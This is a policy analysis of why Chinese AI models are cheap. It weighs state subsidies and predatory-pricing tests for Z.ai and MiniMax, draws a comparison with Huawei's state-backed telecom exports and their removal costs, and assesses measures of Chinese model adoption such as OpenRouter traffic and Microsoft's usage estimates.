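Cheap electricity has a limited effect on the price of a token. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills for data centres that used Chinese chips. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of serving a model, halving the bill lowers that cost by 5%. Chinese chips also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so part of the discount only offsets their higher consumption.

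Shanghai's computing vouchers are modest too. The whole 600 million yuan programme, which many companies share, would pay for less than two months of Z.ai's research. The model vouchers help Chinese customers buy access to models, which increases developers' sales but doesn't directly lower prices abroad.

#### Grants in the company accounts

Neither company lists government grants in its half-year accounts. The nearest category is other income. Z.ai's was 41.4 million yuan, or 2.0% of its loss of 2,072 million yuan, and the company attributes the increase in this income mainly to interest on bank deposits. MiniMax's other income and gains were $8.0 million, or 2.2% of its loss of $358.0 million. Even if all of this income had been grants, it would have covered very little of either loss.

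Grants could also be hidden elsewhere in the accounts. MiniMax's policy is to deduct a grant from the expense it helps to pay for, so a grant for training would lower its reported research costs. Z.ai has 173 million yuan of deferred income on its balance sheet but doesn't explain what it contains. Companies often use this category for grants they have received but not yet used. If all of it were grants, they would equal about 8% of Z.ai's half-year loss.

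Cheap credit could be another hidden benefit. Z.ai owed banks 2.2 billion yuan in unsecured loans at the end of June. If the banks charged two percentage points less than the market rate, the company would save about 22 million yuan in half a year, roughly 1% of its loss. Tax breaks matter even less for now because both companies are losing money. Both have subsidiaries that pay 15% tax on profits instead of the usual 25%, which will be worth much more if the companies become profitable.

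Hidden support would probably have to reach the companies through the price of computing power, which both buy mostly from others. Z.ai reported serving costs of 702.3 million yuan. Its gross profit would disappear if the true cost were 953.9 million yuan, so the hidden subsidy would have to cover:

> 251.6 ÷ 953.9 ≈ 26% of the true cost

For MiniMax the figure is 18%. Cheap electricity alone is unlikely to achieve this, but it might be possible if local governments also paid for buildings and chips, and data-centre operators passed on the savings. The operators' accounts would be the best place to look for such support.

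#### Public money as an investment

State-backed funds are harder to classify. In March 2025, when Z.ai had little revenue, funds and companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments of about 1.8 billion yuan in the company. That was slightly more than Z.ai spent on research in the first half of the year.

Whether the public investment in Z.ai was a subsidy depends on the terms. European officials count a government investment as state aid only if a private investor would not have accepted the same terms. Z.ai had private shareholders too. The company sold shares for HK$116.20 when it listed in January 2026 and for HK$1,588 in July, so a fund that bought before the listing could have made a large profit. But the test concerns what investors could reasonably expect when they invested, and some private investors may have been more willing to invest because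 public funds were there.

Smith's claim is therefore partly right. The Chinese state lowers developers' costs and has helped at least one of them raise money. But the known state support is too small to explain why Chinese models cost a quarter as much as American ones. Efficient design, thin margins and private investment explain much more, at least for these two companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot could receive more or less state support.

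### Predatory pricing

Losing money on research isn't the same as trying to drive competitors out of business. Competition lawyers call a price predatory if a company accepts losses now so that it can charge more after its rivals have left. American courts generally ask two questions, which the Supreme Court set out in a 1993 case about cheap cigarettes, *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*:

1. Is the price below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost?
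2. Does the seller have a realistic prospect of recoupment, meaning that it can earn back the losses through higher prices later?

To judge whether prices are subsidised, many economists compare revenue with avoidable cost, which is what the company would save if it stopped making the sales in question. For API sales, this is mainly the cost of computing power. Z.ai's API revenue easily covered this cost in the first half of 2026, when it spent 622 million yuan to earn 825 million yuan. A year earlier, its costs were about 0.1 million yuan above revenue. These figures are averages, so Z.ai could still be selling one model or subscription below cost.

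The result changes if avoidable cost includes research. The money spent on a finished model is gone whether or not anyone uses it, so it isn't part of the cost of selling another token. But over several years, a developer could stop training new models and save nearly everything it spends on research. Measured over that longer period, both companies sell far below cost. Most American developers probably did too during their early growth, as did many other young technology companies, so this test is of little use in identifying predatory pricing.

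Recovering losses from low prices is harder for an open-weight developer. Suppose a Chinese developer loses $300 million while winning customers who buy $400 million of tokens a year at cost. To recover the loss in three years, it needs an extra $100 million a year, so it has to charge 25% above cost. If the licence lets anyone host the model, a competitor can offer it at 5% above cost. Customers can switch with little work because the weights are identical. The developer then has to match the lower price, which earns it at most an extra $20 million a year, so it needs at least fifteen years to recover its loss.

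European law is stricter on sellers. A dominant company that sells below its average variable cost, which is close to avoidable cost, normally breaks the law even without proof that it would recoup its losses. But Chinese developers earn much less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and are far from dominant in Europe.

#### Kimi K3's licence

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but the licence requires large hosts to pay Moonshot a fee. Moonshot therefore keeps some of the income that would otherwise go to competitors hosting its open weights. The fee also raises those hosts' costs, so they can't undercut Moonshot as easily.

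If the fee were 20% of a host's revenue, a host with a serving cost of 80 cents would have to charge a dollar to break even, which is 25% more than its cost. The developer in the example above needs the same 25% increase to recover its loss in three years. It could charge the higher price itself, and would also receive the fee when customers chose another host. The 20% is an illustration, but any substantial fee works the same way.

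K3's size also helps Moonshot, because few small hosts have enough accelerators to offer it. Hosts that grow large enough to compete seriously will have to pay the fee. MiniMax's latest licence, which claims a share of especially profitable uses, could have a similar effect.

Moonshot still can't set the fee as high as it likes, because customers can switch to an older Kimi model or an open model from DeepSeek or Z.ai. To recoup large losses from customers generally, Chinese developers would have to introduce fees at about the same time and keep American and European open models out of the market. A fee is also an ordinary way to pay for research, and a developer with a steady income from hosts needs less money from investors or the state.

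### A government that wants influence

The recoupment test assumes the seller wants a profit. A government might pay for cheap models because it wants friendly votes at the United Nations, support for its technical standards, or customers for other Chinese products. It would then weigh the subsidy against the political benefit and might never need to raise the price. China's state loans for Huawei's telecom exports may have had similar aims.

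Beijing could easily afford to cover the losses at Z.ai and MiniMax. At the rate of the first half of 2026, the two companies together lose about 9 billion yuan a year. The national AI fund's 60 billion yuan would cover that for more than six years. So low prices could continue even if private investors stopped funding the companies.

But the ability to pay isn't evidence that Beijing is paying for this purpose. A campaign for influence would probably leave one of several traces:

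- Support that depends on foreign sales or users
- Prices well below those that the same developer charges in China, after allowing for taxes and running costs
- Continued public funding for developers that private investors have abandoned

The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax don't show any of these. Both companies can still raise private money, so the third would not have appeared yet. Open weights would also be an odd choice for a government mainly interested in leverage, since it can't withdraw copies it has given away. Cheap access to a Chinese cloud would suit that aim better.

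Foreign governments have few legal remedies even if they find a subsidy. The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s subsidy rules cover goods and let countries respond to harmful subsidies with import duties. The WTO's agreement on services has no comparable rules. A country could therefore put a duty on subsidised Chinese accelerators, but would find it much harder to do the same for tokens from a data centre in China.

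### American support under the same tests

American developers have also relied on investors. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion, or 1.6 times its revenue, on research and development alone. The ratios for Z.ai and MiniMax a year later were 2.2 and 2.5. OpenAI was closer to covering its research costs, but its customers weren't paying the full cost either.

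Free subscriptions abroad are a clearer case of selling below avoidable cost, because every answer uses computing time. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. Google had just started giving many customers of the Indian telephone company Jio eighteen months of its AI Pro plan. Judged on its own, each offer meets the first of the two conditions for predatory pricing, a price below cost.

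OpenAI and Google could more plausibly recoup their losses than the developer of an open-weight Chinese model, because no competitor can host ChatGPT or Gemini at a lower price. They can start charging when the free period ends. Even so, calling the offers predatory would go too far. The two companies compete with each other, and most people who use chatbots already use more than one chatbot. Free trials are also a normal way to introduce a product. A low or zero price in a poor country is therefore weak evidence of predation, whether the seller is American or Chinese.

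Governments in the United States help AI companies mainly through tax breaks. A law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as accelerators in the first year. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, this is worth about 3% of the purchase price compared with spreading the deduction evenly over five years. Profitable companies such as Microsoft and Google benefit most, while loss-making developers gain little at first, as is also the case in China. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax. Virginia gave up $928 million in revenue this way in the 2023 financial year, more than ten times the value of Shanghai's computing vouchers. The comparison is rough, because Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and Shanghai has other programmes.

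Export finance is the American measure most directly aimed at foreign customers. The two federal lenders that may support the exports program would mostly offer loans, which borrowers have to repay, and guarantees, which may never cost anything. If a lender charged two percentage points less than the market on a $1 billion loan for a data centre, the subsidy would be about $20 million a year. American law explicitly ties this help to exports, while Z.ai's and MiniMax's accounts don't show such a link for Chinese support.

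The US government is inconsistent if it treats investor losses, tax relief or state finance as proof of unfair pricing only when the company is Chinese. The two countries' support may still differ in size, but nobody has a complete figure for either, and the Chinese state's direct ownership of banks and funds makes its support harder to trace.

### How long low prices can last

The price of a model already released under an open licence is unlikely to rise much. If Z.ai closed, other companies could keep hosting its open models, and competition would hold the price near the cost of running them. The price of the next model is less certain, because someone has to pay for the research to develop it.

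Analysts expect Z.ai's customers to take over more of that cost. J.P. Morgan forecasts revenue of 5 billion yuan in 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to a note cited in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). To reach that revenue, Z.ai would have to bring in about 4 billion yuan in the second half of the year, more than four times as much as in the first. At its first-half gross margin, that would yield a gross profit of about 1.1 billion yuan, half of what it spent on research in the previous six months. To become profitable, it would have to raise its margin, keep growing or slow its research.

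Investors may become less generous before then. By the end of August, Z.ai's shares had lost nearly half their value since June, when the company was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion, according to The Standard. Z.ai has time because it already has the money from its July share sale, but smaller developers without a listing may have to raise prices, close their best models or look for a buyer sooner.

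A small buyer might be able to bear even a large price increase. Z.ai would have to triple its prices to cover its serving and research costs at the same volume. If Moonshot had to triple its January price too, the health ministry's yearly bill for Kimi K2.5 would rise from $8,800 to about $26,300. That is still less than GPT-5.2 would have cost it in January, though the ministry might now find a cheaper American model. A software company using a hundred times as many tokens would pay an extra $1.75 million a year, so it would have good reason to test a second model before the price changes.

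## What Huawei's telecom exports show about price and dependence

Huawei has sold mobile-network equipment abroad for more than two decades, with help from Chinese state banks and at prices well below its rivals'. Many countries built their networks with it before the United States asked them to stop, and several rich countries have since spent years removing it. This is the best-documented earlier case of a Chinese company winning foreign customers with cheap, state-backed infrastructure.

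### How much the state helped

In the Wall Street Journal article *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise*, Yap (2019) used company statements, land registries and other public records to calculate that state support for Huawei totaled as much as $75 billion.

| Support | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from state lenders | $46 billion | Loans and export credits since 1998, and credit lines for Huawei's customers |
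| Tax relief | Up to $25 billion | Estimated savings from technology-sector incentives, 2008 to 2018 |
| Cheap land | $2 billion | Prices Huawei paid in the city of Dongguan, compared with local averages |
| Grants | $1.6 billion | Huawei's annual reports since 2008 |

The credit figure overstates the subsidy, since more than $30 billion of it consists of credit lines that customers may never use. Huawei told the Journal that customers had seldom used more than 10% of the China Development Bank's line, though its deputy chairman said in 2011 that the bank had lent them $10 billion since 2004. In developing countries, state banks charged these customers about 3% interest, roughly half of China's benchmark rate. On $10 billion of loans, they would save:

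> $10 billion × 3% = $300 million a year

Tax relief, which averaged about $2.3 billion a year, was probably the larger subsidy. Huawei replied that other technology companies could claim the same tax breaks and that its grants were "small and non-material". A Huawei vice-president said the company had "never received any additional or special treatment", according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’*. But in the five years to 2018, Huawei's grants were 17 times as large as Nokia's, and Ericsson reported none. Huawei's European rivals did get help with export credit. By 2018, Swedish authorities had provided about $10 billion in such credit to Sweden's technology and telecom companies.

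Analysts and customers put Huawei's prices about 30% below its competitors'. Huawei's sales passed $100 billion in 2018, and at that scale tax relief, land and grants can explain only a small part of a 30% gap. Lower wages and a huge home market probably explain more.

For a poor buyer, the loan could matter more than the price. In 2009 Huawei offered Pakistan a surveillance system for Islamabad, which Pakistan couldn't afford. China's Export-Import Bank agreed to lend it $124.7 million over 20 years and waive most of the 3% interest, on condition that it chose Huawei. Pakistan went ahead without competitive bids. Suppose it repaid the loan in equal yearly instalments with no interest, and would otherwise have borrowed at 6%:

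> yearly repayment = $124.7 million ÷ 20 ≈ $6.2 million
> present value of 20 repayments at 6% ≈ $71.5 million
> subsidy ≈ $124.7 million − $71.5 million ≈ $53 million, or 43% of the loan

On these assumptions, the loan was worth more to Pakistan than a 30% discount. A competitor would have had to match the bank's loan terms as well as Huawei's offer.

### Who bought and who refused

The American campaign against Huawei began to escalate in 2019. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that countries using the company's equipment could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, observed that few governments went along at first. *The US Way or Huawei* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) used news reports to classify the positions of 70 of the world's larger economies on Huawei's 5G equipment as of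 15 October 2021.

| Position | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 18 | Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| Open, with full use likely | 23 | Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea, Turkey |
| Considerable restrictions, or operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | France, Germany, India, Vietnam |
| Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden, United Kingdom |

After more than two years of American pressure, 41 of the 70 countries were still open to Huawei. Some changed their policy later, including Canada, which announced a ban in May 2022.

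Christie and colleagues then looked for country characteristics that went with a stricter position. They used ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between ranks. One model covered the threat China might pose to a country, using the country's economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing. Another covered security ties with Washington, and a third trade with China and the United States.

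Security ties with the United States were the clearest predictor of a country's position on Huawei. A country with the fewest American troops had a 44% predicted chance of using Huawei fully and a 2% chance of banning it. For a country with the most troops, the chances were 5% and 25%. Countries that bought a larger share of their weapons from the United States also tended to be stricter, and a formal alliance had a weaker effect in the same direction. Kuwait and Qatar were exceptions, as both host large American bases but were in the full-use group.

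Of six trade measures, only the share of a country's imports that came from China had a detectable effect. Christie and colleagues consider the effect small, but their coefficient of −0.082 per percentage point implies that a country with a share ten points higher had less than half the odds of taking a stricter position (e^−0.82 ≈ 0.44). However, the published table has five dividing lines between categories, and a four-step scale needs only three. The numbers may therefore come from a six-step version of the scale that they also tried, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

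The study can't show how much price mattered, because it includes no measure of Huawei's prices, its loans or the equipment countries already had. It also tests security ties and economic size in separate models. Many American allies are rich enough to pay Ericsson's prices, so what looks like loyalty to Washington could partly reflect larger budgets. Countries that buy many cheap Chinese goods may also care more about cost, so imports from China could partly reflect price too. Comparing rival bids and loan offers for the same contracts would be a much better test.

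### What removal has cost

#### United States

Congress decided to pay for removal, mostly by carriers with no more than two million customers. It at first provided only $1.9 billion, about 40% of the $4.98 billion in approved costs. In December 2024 it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, borrow the other $3.08 billion. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

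Progress was much faster once the money arrived. By June 2026, more than six years after Congress passed the law, carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others received extensions to their May deadline. In the latest progress reports, about 35% of carriers complained of delays in getting new equipment, and smaller shares blamed labour shortages, bad weather or slow permits, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

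#### Britain

Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers had already estimated that keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the networks would cost up to £1 billion and delay 5G by a year. They expected a ban on new purchases to add as much as £500 million and another year of delay, excluding the cost of removal, according to Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*. BT and Vodafone warned that they needed at least five years to remove the equipment and that doing it too fast would cause blackouts, according to ITPro's *Vodafone, BT*.

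BT, the former state monopoly, said the Huawei ban cost it £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. It reportedly missed the 31 December 2023 deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network, the central computers that manage calls and data (ISPreview, *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network*, 2024). By March 2026 it had removed all Huawei equipment from its 5G radio network and most of it from 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026).

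Other operators' progress is harder to check. Ofcom, the regulator, sends its findings to the government and holds no list of breaches, according to its response in *Freedom of Information request* (2026). *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported that replacing Huawei equipment had taken longer than expected and cited an analyst who linked it to London's weak 5G service.

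The long deadline kept the cost down. If a radio unit lasts ten years, one that BT installed in 2020 and removed at the end of 2027 would have lost about 30% of its working life, compared with 80% if BT had removed it after two years.

#### Germany and the rest of the EU

German operators must remove critical Huawei components from their core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also deal with software for data lines and for the boxes beside the antennas (Walsroder Zeitung, *Hochrisiko Huawei*, 2026). Who will pay is still undecided. In November 2026 the federal network agency was considering whether to classify 5G base stations as critical too (Semlali, *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, 2026). Doing so could force operators to replace whole installations, because Huawei's parts don't always work with other makers'.

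The European Commission has proposed a law that would tighten the rules across the EU. Deutsche Telekom has urged Berlin to resist it (Seyfferth, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, 2026). Spain, which along with Germany relies most on Chinese suppliers, has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks (El Español, *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei*, 2026).

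Seven operators commissioned GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, to estimate the cost of replacing network equipment from vendors considered risky. Its central estimate for the EU is €35 billion, including €16 billion to €22 billion for mobile networks, according to Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors*. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reports that the upper estimate of €40 billion, or about €90 per connection, is roughly three times what the Commission has suggested.

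The operators don't want to pay for removal, so they benefit from a high estimate. The editor of the trade publication Light Reading also argues that Huawei largely funds the association, partly by being one of the biggest exhibitors at its annual trade fair. Huawei denies any role in the study, and the editor concedes that the numbers may still be right, according to Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* (2026). The Austrian operator Drei expects to pay several hundred million euros for several thousand mobile sites, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026).

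### Whether installed equipment became leverage

Rich countries can therefore afford to replace Huawei's equipment if they have most of a decade to do it. The choice is harder for poorer countries. At €90 a connection, a country with 30 million mobile lines would spend €2.7 billion to replace networks that still worked. Many also had good commercial reasons to stay with Huawei. By 2021 the company had built most of Brazil's 4G network and was running 5G tests with the country's biggest operators, and all three main operators in Algeria had deals with it. Selling one generation of equipment at a low price can thus help a supplier win contracts for the next.

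The high cost of removing Huawei's equipment gives Beijing leverage only if it can credibly threaten to withhold something, and a mobile network, like a cluster of AI chips, keeps running for some time without its supplier. Pakistan made its concession before Huawei had installed anything, when it gave up competitive bidding to get the loan.

American sanctions cut Huawei off from US semiconductor technology in 2020. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* lists the effect of those sanctions among Britain's reasons for designating Huawei a risky supplier. British operators that had bought from Huawei were thus also exposed to American decisions about chips. A country that buys Chinese AI hardware could have the same problem if the maker relies on foreign memory chips.

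When more European governments moved towards bans in November 2026, China's commerce ministry publicly objected and called for fair treatment and respect for market principles. Christie and colleagues suggest that small states may accept Huawei partly because they are less able to withstand retaliation from Beijing. Beijing could retaliate with trade restrictions whether or not a country uses Huawei equipment.

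### Where the comparison with AI holds

How far the telecom case applies to AI depends on the layer.

| | Mobile network | AI data centre | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Thousands of sites | One or a few buildings | A download |
| Supplier finance | Often decisive for poor buyers | Often needed for large projects | Not needed for the weights |
| Useful life | About ten years | Five to six years for accelerators | Until a better model is worth the move |
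| Compatibility | Phones work on any network, but parts of a site may not mix | Common software runs on several chips, but specialised code may not | A rival model can often use the same machines |
| Replacement | Years | Months or years | Hours to weeks for a simple application |

The comparison with telecoms works best for chips and data centres, where the best time to change supplier is also when the machines wear out. Replacing a data centre's accelerators should be physically easier, because engineers don't have to visit thousands of masts. But a country leaving American accelerators would mostly have to rely on Huawei's small output, whereas BT could turn to Ericsson and Nokia.

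Switching cloud providers is expensive, as is switching telecom equipment suppliers. But a cloud customer doesn't own the equipment, so being cut off by its supplier would harm it much sooner than it would harm a telecom operator.

The comparison with Huawei's telecom equipment mostly fails for open-weight models. A health ministry running Qwen could install a French or American model on the same server. Because customers can change models without replacing their hardware, low model prices are unlikely to hold them in the way that low equipment prices held telecom customers.

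The evidence about security ties also applies mainly to hardware. Governments and regulators can decide whose equipment goes into a national 5G network, and they usually have a say in large data centres, but a developer can download a Chinese model without their approval. American troops and arms sales may influence a government's choice of data-centre partner, but they probably have little effect on which models local start-ups use.

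Tied finance could make AI exports more like telecom exports, and both powers can offer it. American diplomats can already refer buyers of approved AI packages to federal lenders, so the American exports program resembles Huawei's old sales method more than a free Chinese model does. China could also finance the "AI in a box" systems that Huawei and Alibaba sell. If a state bank financed one for the ministry on Pakistan's terms, the ministry could replace the model within weeks but would still be repaying the loan more than a decade after the chips had worn out.

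## Which models are used where, and on whose chips

Few countries get their whole AI stack from one power. Chinese models often run on American chips, sometimes in American companies' data centres. The popularity of these models depends heavily on how it is measured. They handle most of the traffic on one large platform for developers, but have few chatbot users in most rich countries and earn a small share of the industry's revenue.

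### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) has the widest comparison between countries. It estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its share was low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea. Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek usage is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* gives shares of 11% to 14% in countries such as Ethiopia and Uganda.

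DeepSeek did best in countries where it had little American competition. Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Iran all face restrictions on American services or have limited access to foreign technology. African users have more choice, and Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success there to its chatbot being free and needing no credit card, and to promotion by Huawei and other partners. Many of DeepSeek's users may never have compared it with ChatGPT, since it also tended to do well where it was the default chatbot on widely sold Chinese phones (Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando, 2026).

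A respectable market share can also mean very few people. Suppose 15% of a country's adults use AI and DeepSeek has 12% of those users:

> 0.15 × 0.12 = 1.8% of adults

Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data that its own software collects. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, adjust these data for differences in device access and for phone use. Microsoft also corrects for internet access and population. But Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom* points out that the data lean towards desktop computers. In a country where most people go online by phone, the estimates use a minority with Windows machines to represent everyone else. The corrections can more easily fix the estimated number of AI users than the estimate of which chatbot they prefer. If DeepSeek owes much of its African audience to Huawei phones, the estimates of its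 use there may be too low.

They also probably miss most uses of DeepSeek's open weights. If a Ugandan bank built its own assistant on a DeepSeek model, customers would see the bank's name, and Microsoft's software would have no obvious way to detect the model.

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which covers the first quarter of the year, uses the same method. The share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8%, reaching 27.5% in rich countries and 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's announcement included no new shares for DeepSeek, so its country figures are now almost a year old.

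### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures are much more recent, but they cover developers rather than the public. *State of AI* counted input and output tokens together, including the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. It classed a model as Chinese if its developer was in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. On that basis, Chinese open models' share of tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. It averaged 13% over 2025.

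*China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026. By July, Akimitsu put their share at about 66%, twice the American share, but Cheng reported that month that they had more than four times the American volume. Such differences can arise because many reports add up only the most popular models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives enough detail for the week to 22 November to show how much this leaves out.

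| Models | Tokens (trillions) | Share of OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models in the top nine | 111.2 | 53% |
| Three American models in the top nine | 19.2 | 9% |
| All other models | 79.6 | 38% |

Chinese models lead by almost six to one within the top nine models. Their share of the whole platform could be between 53% and 91%, depending on who made the hundreds of less popular models. American developers tend to spread their traffic over more versions, so the overall gap is probably smaller than the gap within the top nine.

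Weekly growth rates built on the same kind of list can be badly wrong. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that Chinese traffic grew by 51% in the week to 11 October and American traffic by 17%. Those increases add up to about 32 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's total rose by only 6 trillion. The most likely explanation is that some Chinese models entered the leading group that week and all their traffic was counted as growth.

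Much of the Chinese lead also comes from a single model. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handling 77.8 trillion tokens a week, more than half of the top ten's combined traffic. Without it, the Chinese lead in the top ten falls from nearly 6:1 to about 2:1. Lower positions change quickly, and a Tencent model that had ranked fourth in November lost 65% of its traffic in one week.

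OpenRouter's weekly traffic has grown about 29-fold in a year, from 7.2 trillion tokens to 210 trillion, so its customers today may differ a good deal from those of 2025. The 66% figure is good evidence that developers who can easily switch models often choose Chinese ones, but poor evidence of what a bank in Jakarta uses, since the bank may not use the platform at all.

### How one free model moved the ranking

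On 20 August 2026 Z.ai anonymously put a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a programming tool. Within a week it was the most-used model on both. Z.ai later released it under its own name as GLM-5.3-Flash. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Z.ai reported that the test had drawn more than 62 trillion tokens in six days.

SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) confirms that OpenRouter hosted Ox Alpha for free, and *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* describes an allowance of 100 trillion tokens a day for a week. A programmer could let an agent try a task dozens of times, or process a whole archive as an experiment, without paying.

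By late November, GLM-5.3-Flash was handling 12.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter. The 62 trillion from the free test week also includes traffic on OpenCode, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if half of the test traffic came through OpenCode, weekly use on OpenRouter had fallen by about two-thirds. That is still heavy use for a model that people now mostly pay for, which suggests that the free week won some lasting customers, although many people used the model only while it was free.

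Free models from other countries also count towards the ranking. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra was ninth in early December, with 4.6 trillion tokens. A buyer who wants to know which models customers will pay for should therefore exclude all free versions.

### Downloads, derivatives and research papers

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open-weight models in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%, the Financial Times reported that November.

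Download counts are a weak sign of how much a model is used. A company that rebuilds its test servers every night may download the same small model hundreds of times, while another downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it. Counts of derivatives, such as Qwen's 100,000 on Hugging Face, have a similar problem, because students and hobbyists publish many that nobody else uses. But these counts do show which models people like to modify, and Qwen is very strong by that measure.

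Scientific papers give a better idea of which models people choose deliberately. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models researchers used in work on language models. Of the papers that used a single model family that was open-weight, 60.5% used a Chinese one and nearly half used Qwen. Google's open-weight Gemma appeared in 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's open-weight model in 0.7%.

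Shares are higher in papers that compare several model families, and Qwen appears in 62.1% of those from 2026. But a researcher may include Qwen only as a point of comparison, so the single-family papers are more informative. Researchers need to inspect and retrain models far more often than most businesses do, so they have a stronger reason to want the weights.

### What the money shows

American developers do much better when measured by spending than by tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of customer spending there. Those shares imply that customers paid about seven times as much for an average Anthropic token as for an average token from all other developers (88 ÷ 12).

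The difference persisted in November. OpenRouter's customers spent more on coding than on any other task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, according to Chen (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, a substantial share for a Chinese model but less than half of Claude's.

Spending figures from outside OpenRouter favour American companies still more. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, tracks which AI companies its customers pay, and OpenAI and Anthropic lead its index. Ramp's customers are all in the United States, though, so the index can't show what buyers in Brazil or Kenya choose. It also wouldn't identify a customer who runs Qwen on a rented server, because that customer pays the cloud company.

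Revenue is the right measure of whether a developer can pay for its next model, but it badly understates the use of open-weight models, which are usually free to download.

### Why the measures disagree

A made-up country shows how all these measures might be right at once. One million residents chat with ChatGPT, each using 2,000 tokens a day, and 5% of them pay $20 a month. A hundred programmers run agents on a DeepSeek model, each using 50 million tokens a day, and pay DeepSeek's January 2026 price of $0.32 per million tokens.

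| Measure | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Tokens per day | 2 billion | 5 billion | 71% |
| Revenue per month | $1,000,000 | $48,000 | 5% |

The token count gives most weight to people who automate long tasks, whose large bills give them good reason to look for a cheap model. In the user count, a programmer running fifty agents and a schoolchild asking one question each count as one user. Including free trials would widen the gap between the token share and the revenue share, and self-hosting would leave some of DeepSeek's use out of all three counts.

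Reports that a well-known company uses Chinese AI can mislead in the same way, because a single experiment is enough to get a company listed as an adopter. Cheng lists DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens among companies that have adopted Chinese AI tools, but Airbnb told CNBC that its AI "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" and that its use of Chinese ones was limited.

The largest gap in the evidence is private use, because nobody systematically counts the open-weight models running inside hospitals, banks and ministries outside China. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to base their decisions on how people deploy these models, which would require surveying organisations rather than ranking websites again.

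Together, the measures show that Chinese models do better with developers than with the public, except where American services are unavailable or Chinese phones come with DeepSeek installed.

### Chinese models on American chips

A country that adopts a Chinese model doesn't usually have to adopt Chinese hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 inference providers headquartered outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. American hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes resources to help companies run them.

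Feldgoise and colleagues see a contradiction in the Trump administration's policy. It wants both American chips and American models to win abroad, but each new data centre full of Nvidia accelerators can also run DeepSeek's models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* similarly argues that when chips are sold to China, nothing stops the buyers from using them to train or run non-American models.

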